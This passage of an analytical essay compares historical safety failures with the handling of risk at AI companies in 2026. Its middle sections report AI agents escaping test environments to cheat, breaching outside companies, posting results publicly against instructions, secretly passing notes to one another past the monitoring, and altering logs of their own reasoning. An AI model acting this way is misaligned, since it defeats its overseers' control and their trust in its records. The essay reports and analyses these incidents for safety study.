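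Good tests have also become expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder version of a popular security test, in which a model has to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1–2 million before anyone ran a model on it. One AI company told Canal not to worry because its model could find new flaws on the open internet, which would be cheaper but would involve flaws in software that people were using.

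Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with competition and would remain even if evaluators had six months and unlimited access. Many models now score so well on routine security tests that evaluators can learn little from the results about which one is more dangerous. Models also cheat more and increasingly notice when someone is testing them, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher.

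Lawrence Chan nevertheless attributes the short deadlines, limited access and high costs to the fact that companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but does accept access to their models and free use of them. Taking no payment makes METR more independent than Boeing's authorised representatives, whose salaries Boeing paid, but it still needs a company's permission to do its work.

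METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest that an evaluator can criticise a company openly and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI taking over research and development. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, as it thought Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access" to its internal data.

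This evidence covers only one prominent evaluator and one company, though. A smaller evaluator may have more to lose by offending a client, and nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to publish.

### What came out after July 2026

Two failures at OpenAI became public within days of each other. The first involved a model that could work on a problem unsupervised for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited group of staff had been using it under monitoring when it began to behave in ways that pre-release tests had not covered. In one case, staff had told the model to report a result only on an internal channel, but it got round the restrictions on its test environment and also posted the result on a public website. Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions, so OpenAI had not designed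 its tests for a model that kept trying.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company gave no figures for the replay, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account on 20 July.

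The leak also hurt OpenAI commercially, because other teams had seen the model's result before OpenAI took it down, and they used it in their own work. In this case, protecting the company's secrets and controlling the model required the same precautions.

The second failure was the breach of Hugging Face. The public learned about it, and about similar incidents, in stages. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, a Fortune article, gives most of the sequence:

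| When it became public | What people learned | Who made it known |
|---|---|---|
| July | An autonomous AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in order to cheat on it | OpenAI and Fortune |
| Late July | The same agents had breached a second company | Fortune |
| Late July | Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies during tests | Anthropic |
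| August | OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the breach | Fortune |
| August | OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI's agents had escaped from another test | OpenAI |

The months of note-passing are the most troubling part of this sequence for safety knowledge. If someone at OpenAI had noticed and understood the notes, the company could have had a warning long before the breach. This looks like Texas City, where nobody checked the computer records of the overfilled tower. Nothing in the sequence shows that anyone saw the notes and kept quiet.

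OpenAI argued on 20 July that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, so companies must also monitor models in limited use and be ready to stop them. This approach is sensible, and the case of the long-running model is a fair example of it working. But monitoring can also miss things, as it did before the Hugging Face breach. The breach does not prove that OpenAI's remedy fails, because the new monitor was built for internal use of one model and may not have been running in the test that went wrong.

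### Tests with the safeguards switched off

OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test that led to the breach. Anthropic said its models had also been running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. There is a good reason to test this way, because finding the most harm a model could do requires removing the filters that would make it refuse. The test environment alone then has to contain the model, and in these cases it did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic's models had not technically escaped, since the company had accidentally given them internet access.

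Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought missing safeguards and too little red teaming may have contributed to some of the incidents, but did not say which ones. He also suspected the tests companies publish before a release do not reflect how they use the models internally. Chan is not hostile to the industry, having just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

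Haste may have contributed to these problems, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned in its account a launch date that forced anyone to skip a precaution. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, had similar trouble. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during its security tests, including attempts to create fake identities online, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Commercial pressure cannot explain why a government institute failed to contain a model, so part of the problem is that nobody yet knows how to test such models safely.

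Investigators also had trouble working out what had happened. Sam Manning, a colleague of Alan Chan's, said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning. In the earlier cases, such as GM's, the evidence might be scattered or badly labelled, but investigators did not have to deal with a product that tampered with it. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to go through the records "super, super unreliable".

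### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Safety knowledge also includes how fast a company's models are improving. If each new generation arrives in half the time, testers have about half as long to understand it before the next. Outsiders cannot measure that pace well from released products, because companies use their newest models internally first.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models as they stood on 15 July. The company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was also just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two, and it left this out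 of the public version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". One of Anthropic's own indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

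The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A reader who saw only "not yet" in August could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was still some way below it.

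In fairness to Anthropic, its public wording matched its best estimate, and it gave the fuller version to the evaluator most likely to notice the difference. A company determined to hide the figure would be unlikely to do that. The omission still mattered, because most people who might have acted on the report, including lawmakers and prospective investors, had only the public version.

The official position soon changed. In early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's reviews came out between the two statements, but that does not show they caused the change.

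### What METR saw and could not publish

For its wider study, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, reviewing benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on how Anthropic trains them, and interviewing staff. It did not request or get the chance to try the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They were unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3.

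Access to unreleased models made a difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that including these models makes it hard to believe that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, as someone who looked only at released models could argue. One benchmark-based estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it included recent internal models.

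Readers have to take much of this on trust. The study's terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and METR to disclose that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left the main conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra notes that the removed evidence included METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that METR's analysis of what might slow progress is also missing, though METR reported finding no bottleneck.

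Anthropic's stated reason was that the missing material was confidential and could "accelerate other AI developers". This could reflect commercial interest, since a company about to sell shares to the public would want to keep its research methods from competitors. It could also reflect a worry that AI is developing too fast, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

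Both motives lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell from them which mattered more. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR itself was uncertain, so full publication might have improved the debate without resolving it.

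Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the study at all. An earlier project shows that secrecy on this scale can be avoided. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against the companies' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November study, however, asked how Anthropic improves its models so quickly, and the answer to that would be far more valuable to a competitor.

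The companies have also published unflattering information about themselves. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its automated safety filters that went unnoticed for 11 months and affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he at first doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to reveal. His praise was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst facts, which readers of a voluntary report cannot check.

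### What employees fear

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios about models that the companies had not released. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and employees who understood what a release would mean told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees felt that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

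All of these sources are anonymous, and the article does not say how many of the two dozen expressed the fear about profits. That fear is also a prediction, and the article does not report any of them describing a particular release that an executive approved for money against the advice of safety staff. Worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist than their contented colleagues. But the sources know the unreleased models far better than outsiders do, and they have obvious reasons to stay anonymous. Their statements are decent evidence that many people inside the companies are alarmed, but weak evidence about what the executives will do.

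In response, OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The remark about internal models is hard to dispute after July, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. It also weakens the case for a compromise some people at the companies favour, which is to keep the strongest models for internal use.

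### Pausing while a rival carries on

The companies have slowed down several times in 2026, which is the best evidence against the employees' fear:

| Date | Decision | Reason given | Known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI suspended internal use of its long-running model | Behaviour that its tests had missed | Limited use had resumed several weeks before 20 July |
| August | OpenAI paused part of its work on a new model, Astra, and slowed its release | Possibly critical cybersecurity risks | Unclear |
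| September | OpenAI paused some training | Another escape from a test | Unclear |
| November | Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model | Security and alignment, meaning work to make a model act as intended | At least six weeks, to January |

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, though it did not claim to know that it had. The decision stands out because it put the burden of proof on the case for release, unlike at Thiokol in 1986, where inconclusive evidence led to a launch. OpenAI always said that it would release Astra eventually.

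OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. It said most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise it. But a company that changes its limits while a valuable product is close to one of them will face suspicion, and outsiders will need to compare the two versions carefully.

Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need one for its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August report. In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to pause development if models reached certain abilities. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI stopped some of its work while its main rival was saying publicly that it could safely continue, a situation in which one would expect competition to discourage a pause.

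Anthropic began its own delay in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

### What the delays cost

There appears to be no public figure for the money or customers lost to any of these delays. The clearest estimate concerns time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay can have such a small effect if most of the research continues. If the estimate is right, Anthropic probably gave up little of its technical position, and the delay's main benefit would be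 the security and alignment work done during those weeks.

OpenAI also remained among the leading AI developers after the Astra pause. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By December a later version was among the strongest models available to the public. Anthropic, which kept working in August, was the rival most likely to have gained from the pause, but by November it was holding back as well. These facts suggest that OpenAI could bear the cost of the pause, but they don't show what it would have earned by releasing Astra sooner.

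Investors may judge the cost differently from researchers. According to Axios, The Information reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, though another investor found the company's warnings credible. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended.

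Not pausing might also have hurt OpenAI. Freedman argued that without a pause, even more of its researchers would have left. Several senior people had recently gone, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who had defended the company's shorter tests the year before.

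## What the cases share, where they differ, and why no one need lie

OpenAI's pause over Astra was unusual. In most of the seven cases, doubts about safety did not stop the work, because knowledge of the danger was lost before it could affect a decision. The table shows what happened in each case at the five stages, from looking for a hazard to acting on it.

| Case | Looking | Recording | Interpreting | Passing on | Acting |
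|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Partly: too few tests of cold seals | Held | Broke: growing damage became acceptable | Broke: NASA's top managers never heard the objection | Broke: managers overruled the engineers |
| GM's ignition switch | Held: early tests found the fault | Broke: the new switch kept the old part number | Broke: stalling counted as an inconvenience | Broke: lawyers and engineers held separate pieces | Broke: about 20 months passed before the recall |
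| Texas City | Partly: surveys found the danger, but nobody checked the tower's records | Broke: operators did not report high levels | Broke: a low injury rate passed for safety | Partly: executives saw some warnings and missed others | Broke: BP ordered more cuts |
| 737 MAX design | Broke: no new failure analysis after MCAS grew stronger | Held: the ten-second result was on file | Broke: an engineer called the hazard "not safety" | Broke: the FAA and pilots did not know | Broke: the plane kept flying after the first crash |
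| Boeing's door plug | Broke: no inspector looked | Broke: nobody wrote a removal record | Broke: Boeing answered confusion with longer instructions | Broke: the warning sat in another database | Partly: a risk review was unfinished |
| GPT-4o update | Broke: no test for flattery | Partly: testers' doubts stayed vague | Broke: return visits counted as success | Partly: accounts differ | Broke, then held: OpenAI launched, then withdrew it within days |
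| AI models in 2026 | Broke: tests and monitoring missed new behaviour | Partly: AI agents tried to alter the record | Unclear | Partly: public reports left out important facts | Mostly held: companies paused some work |

Some of these entries are debatable. The operators at Texas City, for example, may have failed to report high liquid levels because they did not see them as a hazard, which would be a failure of interpretation. But interpretation failed in all of the first six cases. People had the relevant information and classified it as something harmless, such as "customer convenience".

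The AI cases failed at an earlier stage than most of the others. At Thiokol, GM and BP, someone had found the danger years before the accident or the recall. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and in 2026 its tests did not check whether a model would keep trying to get around restrictions. All seven cases went wrong in some way, so they cannot show how often a company under similar pressure gets through all five stages without a failure.

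### Differences between the cases

This kind of failure does not require a profit motive, since NASA's promises of frequent flights put its managers under much the same pressure as a sales target would. Outside regulation did not prevent it at GM or Boeing, which both answered to regulators with legal powers. NASA, by contrast, approved its own launches, and OpenAI decided for itself when to release GPT-4o. Regulators mattered more afterwards, when the FAA could ground the 737 MAX and limit its production.

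Faults are easier to recognise in older technology. GM had a written specification for its switch, and its staff could check the switch against it with fish-weighing scales. There was no agreed limit on how much a chatbot may flatter its users. A company with a mature product has less excuse for missing a fault, because a company with a new one can pass every test it has and still know little about the product's faults.

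It also matters whether people knew of the hazard or only suspected it. Thiokol's engineers strongly suspected a danger they could not prove. Some of GM's staff knew from spring 2012 that the switch was disabling airbags, and Boeing knew for more than a year that an alert did not work on most of its planes. Ignorance or sincere error cannot explain what happened at GM and Boeing during those periods. It can explain much of what came before, and economists have worked out several ways a company can end up ignorant without anyone in it lying.

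### When it pays not to test

Suppose a company is about to launch a product that has a serious defect with probability p. A test that would certainly find the defect costs c, including the cost of the delay, and a fix costs F. If the company launches a defective product without testing, the harm comes to D, and the company bears a share s of it through lawsuits, fines and lost sales.

The test is worth running for the company if p(sD − F) > c, and for society if p(D − F) > c. The only difference is s, the share of the harm that the company bears.

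Suppose a product has a 5% chance of a defect that would cause $10 billion of harm. Testing for the defect costs $200 million, and fixing it costs $1 billion. Fixing it would save society $9 billion, so the test is worth 5% of that, or $450 million, which is more than twice its cost. A company that bears 30% of the harm would save only $2 billion by fixing the defect, so the test is worth $100 million to the company, which is less than the test costs. The company gains from testing only if it bears more than half of the harm.

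This company would still fix the defect if it knew about it, because its share of the harm is $3 billion and the fix costs $1 billion. The same is true of any company that bears more than 10% of the harm. But a company that bears between 10% and 50% would rather not look for the defect. Its managers can truthfully say that they would never sell a product they knew to be dangerous.

Competition makes this worse by raising the cost of delay. If a rival's launch adds $100 million to that cost, the test pays for itself only if the company bears more than 70% of the harm. Optimism also discourages testing. If managers think the chance of a defect is 2%, they will skip the test even if the company would bear all of the harm, because the expected loss is only 2% of $9 billion, or $180 million.

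A company may bear only a small share of a very large harm. One worth $100 billion, for example, can bear at most a tenth of a $1 trillion harm. An online essay, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, describes a hypothetical AI company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. The gamble is the better financial choice, because the end of the world is financially no worse for the company than bankruptcy.

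This sum can influence a decision even if nobody does it. If a project's budget covers the tests but not later accidents, a manager who tries to stay within the budget will test too little. Because no one has to do the sum, the model is hard to check against the cases. As the inequality would predict, Boeing did not repeat its ten-second simulator exercise with ordinary crews, but no document shows that anyone avoided doing so for fear of the result.

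### Rewarding only what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of employees who divide their attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measurable task, such as output, draws attention away from tasks that are hard to measure, such as maintenance.

In a simplified version that ignores luck in the measurements, the best bonus for an extra hour of measurable work is v − kw, where v is the value of that hour, w is the value of an hour of the other work, and k is how many hours of the other work the employee drops to make room. Suppose an hour of production is worth $100 and an hour of maintenance $200. If each extra hour of production displaces 24 minutes of maintenance, the company gains only $20 and should pay a bonus of no more than $20. If it displaces half an hour or more, the company should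 pay no production bonus. This assumes that people will do some maintenance without extra pay, out of habit or professional pride.

BP did almost the opposite at Texas City, where half of the bonus depended on cost. Its safety bonus may not have helped much, because it rewarded a low injury rate. A bonus for one kind of safety can draw attention away from another, just as a bonus for production can. OpenAI had a related problem when it gave great weight to how many users came back the next day and had no metric for what worried its testers.

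The employees in this model know what they are neglecting. That fits a plant manager who postpones repairs to meet a budget, but is a poorer fit for the BP managers who apparently believed that a low injury rate meant a safe refinery.

### How denial spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how people who have all seen the same warning can come to share a false belief. In the model, people working on a joint project enjoy looking forward to success and dislike dread. When bad news arrives, each can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Denial feels better for a while but leads to wasted effort.

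The choice depends on what colleagues do. If they ignore the warning and so make the eventual losses worse, the truth becomes more frightening and there is more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". It does not happen when colleagues' optimism is useful even in bad times, as it often is in a sports team, because their denial then improves everyone's prospects and makes the bad news easier to accept.

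Bénabou also derives a condition under which denial and realism can each sustain themselves in the same group. In simplified notation, it is

(1 − q)(H − L) < d(−L).

Here q is the chance of good news, d is the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues, H is the value of carrying on after good news, and L is its value after bad news, which is negative because carrying on then does harm. The left side is the ordinary appeal of believing that all is well. The right side is the damage done by colleagues in denial, which a person can avoid thinking about by joining them in denial. People's taste for hope must also fall within a range, since people who care little about hope will face the facts whatever their colleagues do.

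Suppose carrying on is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news. If good news comes nine times out of ten, the condition holds once more than 20% of each person's payoff depends on colleagues. If good and bad news are equally likely, it can never hold. Contagious denial is therefore most plausible where disasters are rare and people's payoffs depend heavily on their colleagues. Two companies with similar staff and identical warnings could settle into opposite habits, one denying the warnings and the other heeding them.

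According to Bénabou, the enterprises most at risk have new and complex technology that is usually profitable but occasionally disastrous, and members who cannot easily leave. Shares and pensions can tie people to a company. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. OpenAI's staff, who could sell their shares only when the company arranged a sale, also stood to gain or lose a lot from their colleagues' judgement.

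Denial mostly spreads from managers to their staff. If managers misjudge a danger, their staff may lose their jobs, whereas a manager loses little if one employee is too optimistic. Employees therefore have more reason to avoid noticing their managers' mistakes than managers have to avoid noticing their employees' mistakes. In the version of Bénabou's model with one manager and one worker, the worker's attitude affects the manager's only when both are in partial denial. The group would do better to commit in advance to hearing bad news, because nobody may want to listen once it arrives.

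*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes an episode at Silicon Valley Bank that looks like denial. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. It then changed core assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen.

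There is decent evidence that individuals deceive themselves in this way. Bénabou cites experiments in which people gave too little weight to bad news about their own IQ scores, and some paid not to learn the exact result. Another study found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble than lawyers or analysts in other fields. They were spending their own money, so they presumably believed prices would rise. Bénabou had no formal study of such beliefs across a whole firm, only case studies and official reports.

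Bénabou's model is also hard to tell apart from Vaughan's normalization of deviance, which does not depend on anyone wanting good news. Showing the same data to people with nothing at stake could help separate the two. At GM, outsiders were the first to connect the switch with the airbags, which fits Bénabou's model. But Vaughan's theory predicts this too, because the outsiders had never heard stalling described as an inconvenience. Boisjoly is a harder case for Bénabou, because he depended on Thiokol as much as his colleagues did and still faced the facts. The model can explain him by assuming he valued hope less, but similar adjustments could make it fit almost anyone.

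### Five managers and one warning

Bad news can also disappear without anyone denying it. If it goes through five managers and each passes on 80% of what he hears, 33% reaches the top. Each manager can honestly believe that he nearly always reports problems. If each passes on 90%, the figure rises to 59%. Each would have to pass on about 98% for 90% to reach the top.

Good news usually reaches the top of a company more easily than bad news. Suppose half of the reports from the factory floor are bad news, and all of the good reports but only a third of the bad ones reach the chief executive. Bad news then makes up only a quarter of what the chief executive hears.

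This arithmetic assumes that the managers decide independently. If they all leave out the same kinds of report, the first manager removes them and the other four have nothing left to remove, so 80% gets through. The total is higher, but one type of warning, perhaps the type that is hard to put into numbers, never arrives.

Filtering is a good explanation for why the one-page chart on the O-rings that reached NASA headquarters didn't mention temperature. It explains little about Thiokol's decision the night before the launch, because the managers heard the engineers directly.

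### Warnings that speed up a rival

A company may also keep quiet about a danger because a warning would reveal information to its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but it also showed other AI developers how capable the model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem.

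In Ding's model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning. A warning lets outsiders protect themselves, but it also leads a rival to suspect that the laboratory is ahead. The rival may then speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In one numerical example, they publish 18% of their dangerous findings, whereas less advanced laboratories publish 28%. Outsiders therefore learn about a smaller share of the hazards that advanced laboratories find, even if nobody falsifies anything.

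Even so, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk if the laboratory's only benefit from a warning is that it makes an accident that would also harm the laboratory less likely. A laboratory with no other motive would not warn if it expected the rival's reaction to outweigh the protection. Outside rewards for warnings can upset this balance:

| Outside reward for a warning | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
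|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.02 |
| Small | 38% | −0.04 |
| Medium | 61% | −0.02 |
| Large | 100% | +0.08 |

Ding invented these numbers, so only their pattern matters. A small reward draws out useful warnings, but a large one does more harm than good. In the medium case, adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings cuts the share of warnings that provoke the rival from 61% to 8%.

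It is unclear whether real companies meet the condition under which warnings are harmless. Outside rewards such as publicity could keep a company from meeting it, and OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". The condition can also fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while the faster race endangers everyone else. Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

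### Do past disasters describe AI companies?

Several papers published in 2026 argue that AI companies are repeating old mistakes. Barkett and colleagues examine *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They find four mechanisms that they argue are also at work in AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from a wider set of disasters, including Chernobyl. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and uses "ethics suppression" to mean that ethical review formally exists but has little effect on decisions.

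Some of this applies well to AI companies. OpenAI had not designed tests for a persistent model because earlier models had stopped when they met restrictions, which is a clear example of false assurance from past success. The GPT-4o case, where good test results outweighed the testers' unease, supports Kroll and colleagues' complaint that developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues are right that AI companies largely define, run and enforce their own safety tests. In one respect this arrangement is even weaker than Boeing's, because Boeing's authorised representatives at least had a formal duty to the FAA.

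Other parallels rest on much less evidence. Kroll and colleagues say that at AI companies "safety review lacks veto power" and that staff route findings about harm through lawyers and public relations. Their table of lessons gives no source for either statement and names no company. Their best evidence from inside a company is the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, that Meta ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Her allegation is serious, but it concerns a social network, not the testing of frontier models.

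Frimpong relied entirely on public, secondary sources and acknowledges that they don't show internal decisions. The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Frimpong selected companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics or governance, so the study was almost certain to find both. It did not compare them with a company under less pressure. Microsoft showed less visible evidence of conflict, but Frimpong still counts it as an example of the same risk.

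Barkett and colleagues are more careful about the limits of their argument. They concede that they have no "smoking gun", and that safety researchers' resignations and revised safety policies could also reflect organisations learning under difficult conditions. They add that engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas an odd answer from an AI model may or may not mean anything. They also acknowledge that AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. But they overstate one contrast when they write that the four mechanisms "appeared singly" in the old cases and appear together in AI. Earlier in the same section they say that the old cases share all four, and the 737 MAX alone shows at least three.

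Barkett and colleagues also propose a useful test, which they have not carried out. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new safety findings. If they are drifting, the policies should change after competitors' moves and loosen over time. In 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, and in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Both changes fit drift, but two examples prove little, and a looser rule may also reflect a better understanding of the risk. The pauses later in 2026 count against a simple story of drift.

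*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* lists ways a company of decent people could still act recklessly. It might hire people who already think the risk is low, split information between teams, or penalize dissent. The essay offers these as possibilities, not as a description of any real company. In the comments, someone writing as an OpenAI employee agreed that "selective hiring is very real", because people who fear human extinction often refuse to join, or leave under stress. But this person doubted that secrecy between teams or the firing of dissenters explained much. The commenter wrote that teams in a large company don't talk to each other by default, and that getting them to do so takes constant effort. This is one person's guess, but it fits structural secrecy better than a plan to hide anything.

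Another commenter pointed out that many AI employees think their company must survive because a less responsible one would take its place. A GM engineer could hardly have argued that recalling the Cobalt would give the car market to a more dangerous company. An AI employee can make that argument, and one who accepts it will see commercial success as a way to protect safety and feel less conflict between the two, even when a launch is too early. The argument may sometimes be correct, and the older cases offer little guidance on it.

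### Can a company itself have a vice?

It may seem right to call a company careless even if nobody there lies and nobody in particular is careless. Philosophers disagree about what that means. On the simplest view, a company has an epistemic vice only if enough of its members have it. De Rooij (2022), in *Group Character*, argues that a group can have a vice without enough of its members having it. A board might routinely dismiss new ideas in its meetings even though each member is open-minded about them, so the board would behave narrow-mindedly without having any narrow-minded members.

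The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues instead that a group has a trait if its members openly commit to it together. This might work for a small committee. But Boeing had more than 150,000 employees in 65 countries, most of whom would never meet, and it is hard to see when they could have jointly committed to being arrogant. Negligence is even harder to explain this way, since it may be a failure to commit to anything.

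De Rooij and Boudewijn de Bruin prefer a functionalist account in the thesis's chapter on Boeing, which they wrote together and also published as *Real Life Collective Epistemic Virtue and Vice* (2022). On this view, a company has a vice if its structure, including who reports to whom and how it reaches decisions, makes it behave as a person with that vice would. A company with good epistemic habits gives people jobs that suit their intellectual strengths, helps them use those strengths, and has safeguards for when they fail.

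The history of the 737 MAX bears out the points about support and safeguards. The argument about unsuitable appointments is much weaker. De Rooij and de Bruin write that James McNerney, Boeing's chief executive from 2005 to 2015, had no experience of aviation when he arrived, but he had run General Electric's aircraft engine business before his previous job at 3M. They do warn against treating his appointment as a direct cause of the crashes.

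Meyer (2023), in *The epistemic vices of corporations*, looked for such vices in 1.3 million anonymous employee reviews of 868 American companies. Meyer picked out critical adjectives about how companies handle information and used statistics to find which ones tend to occur together. These fell into six clusters, which Meyer named incompetence, unreliability, fragmentation, ambiguity, complexity and dishonesty. Only dishonesty has much to do with lying. Meyer argues that ambiguity and complexity can belong only to groups of people. Boeing's instruction on removing parts is a good example of complexity.

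The reviews show what employees complain about, which may not be what causes accidents. Meyer did not test whether companies with more of these complaints have more accidents, and people who post reviews may be unusually unhappy. Still, the study suggests that many employees think their companies handle information badly for reasons other than dishonesty.

De Rooij also considers whether companies lack stable characters and behave well or badly depending on the pressure they are under. Some philosophers came to doubt that people have stable characters after an experiment at Princeton, in which students in a hurry were much less likely to stop and help a stranger who seemed ill. Boeing, Enron and Volkswagen all had good reputations until competition or ambitious targets put them under pressure. De Rooij replies that a vice can be local, so that a company may be reliably careless in one kind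 of situation without being careless in general.

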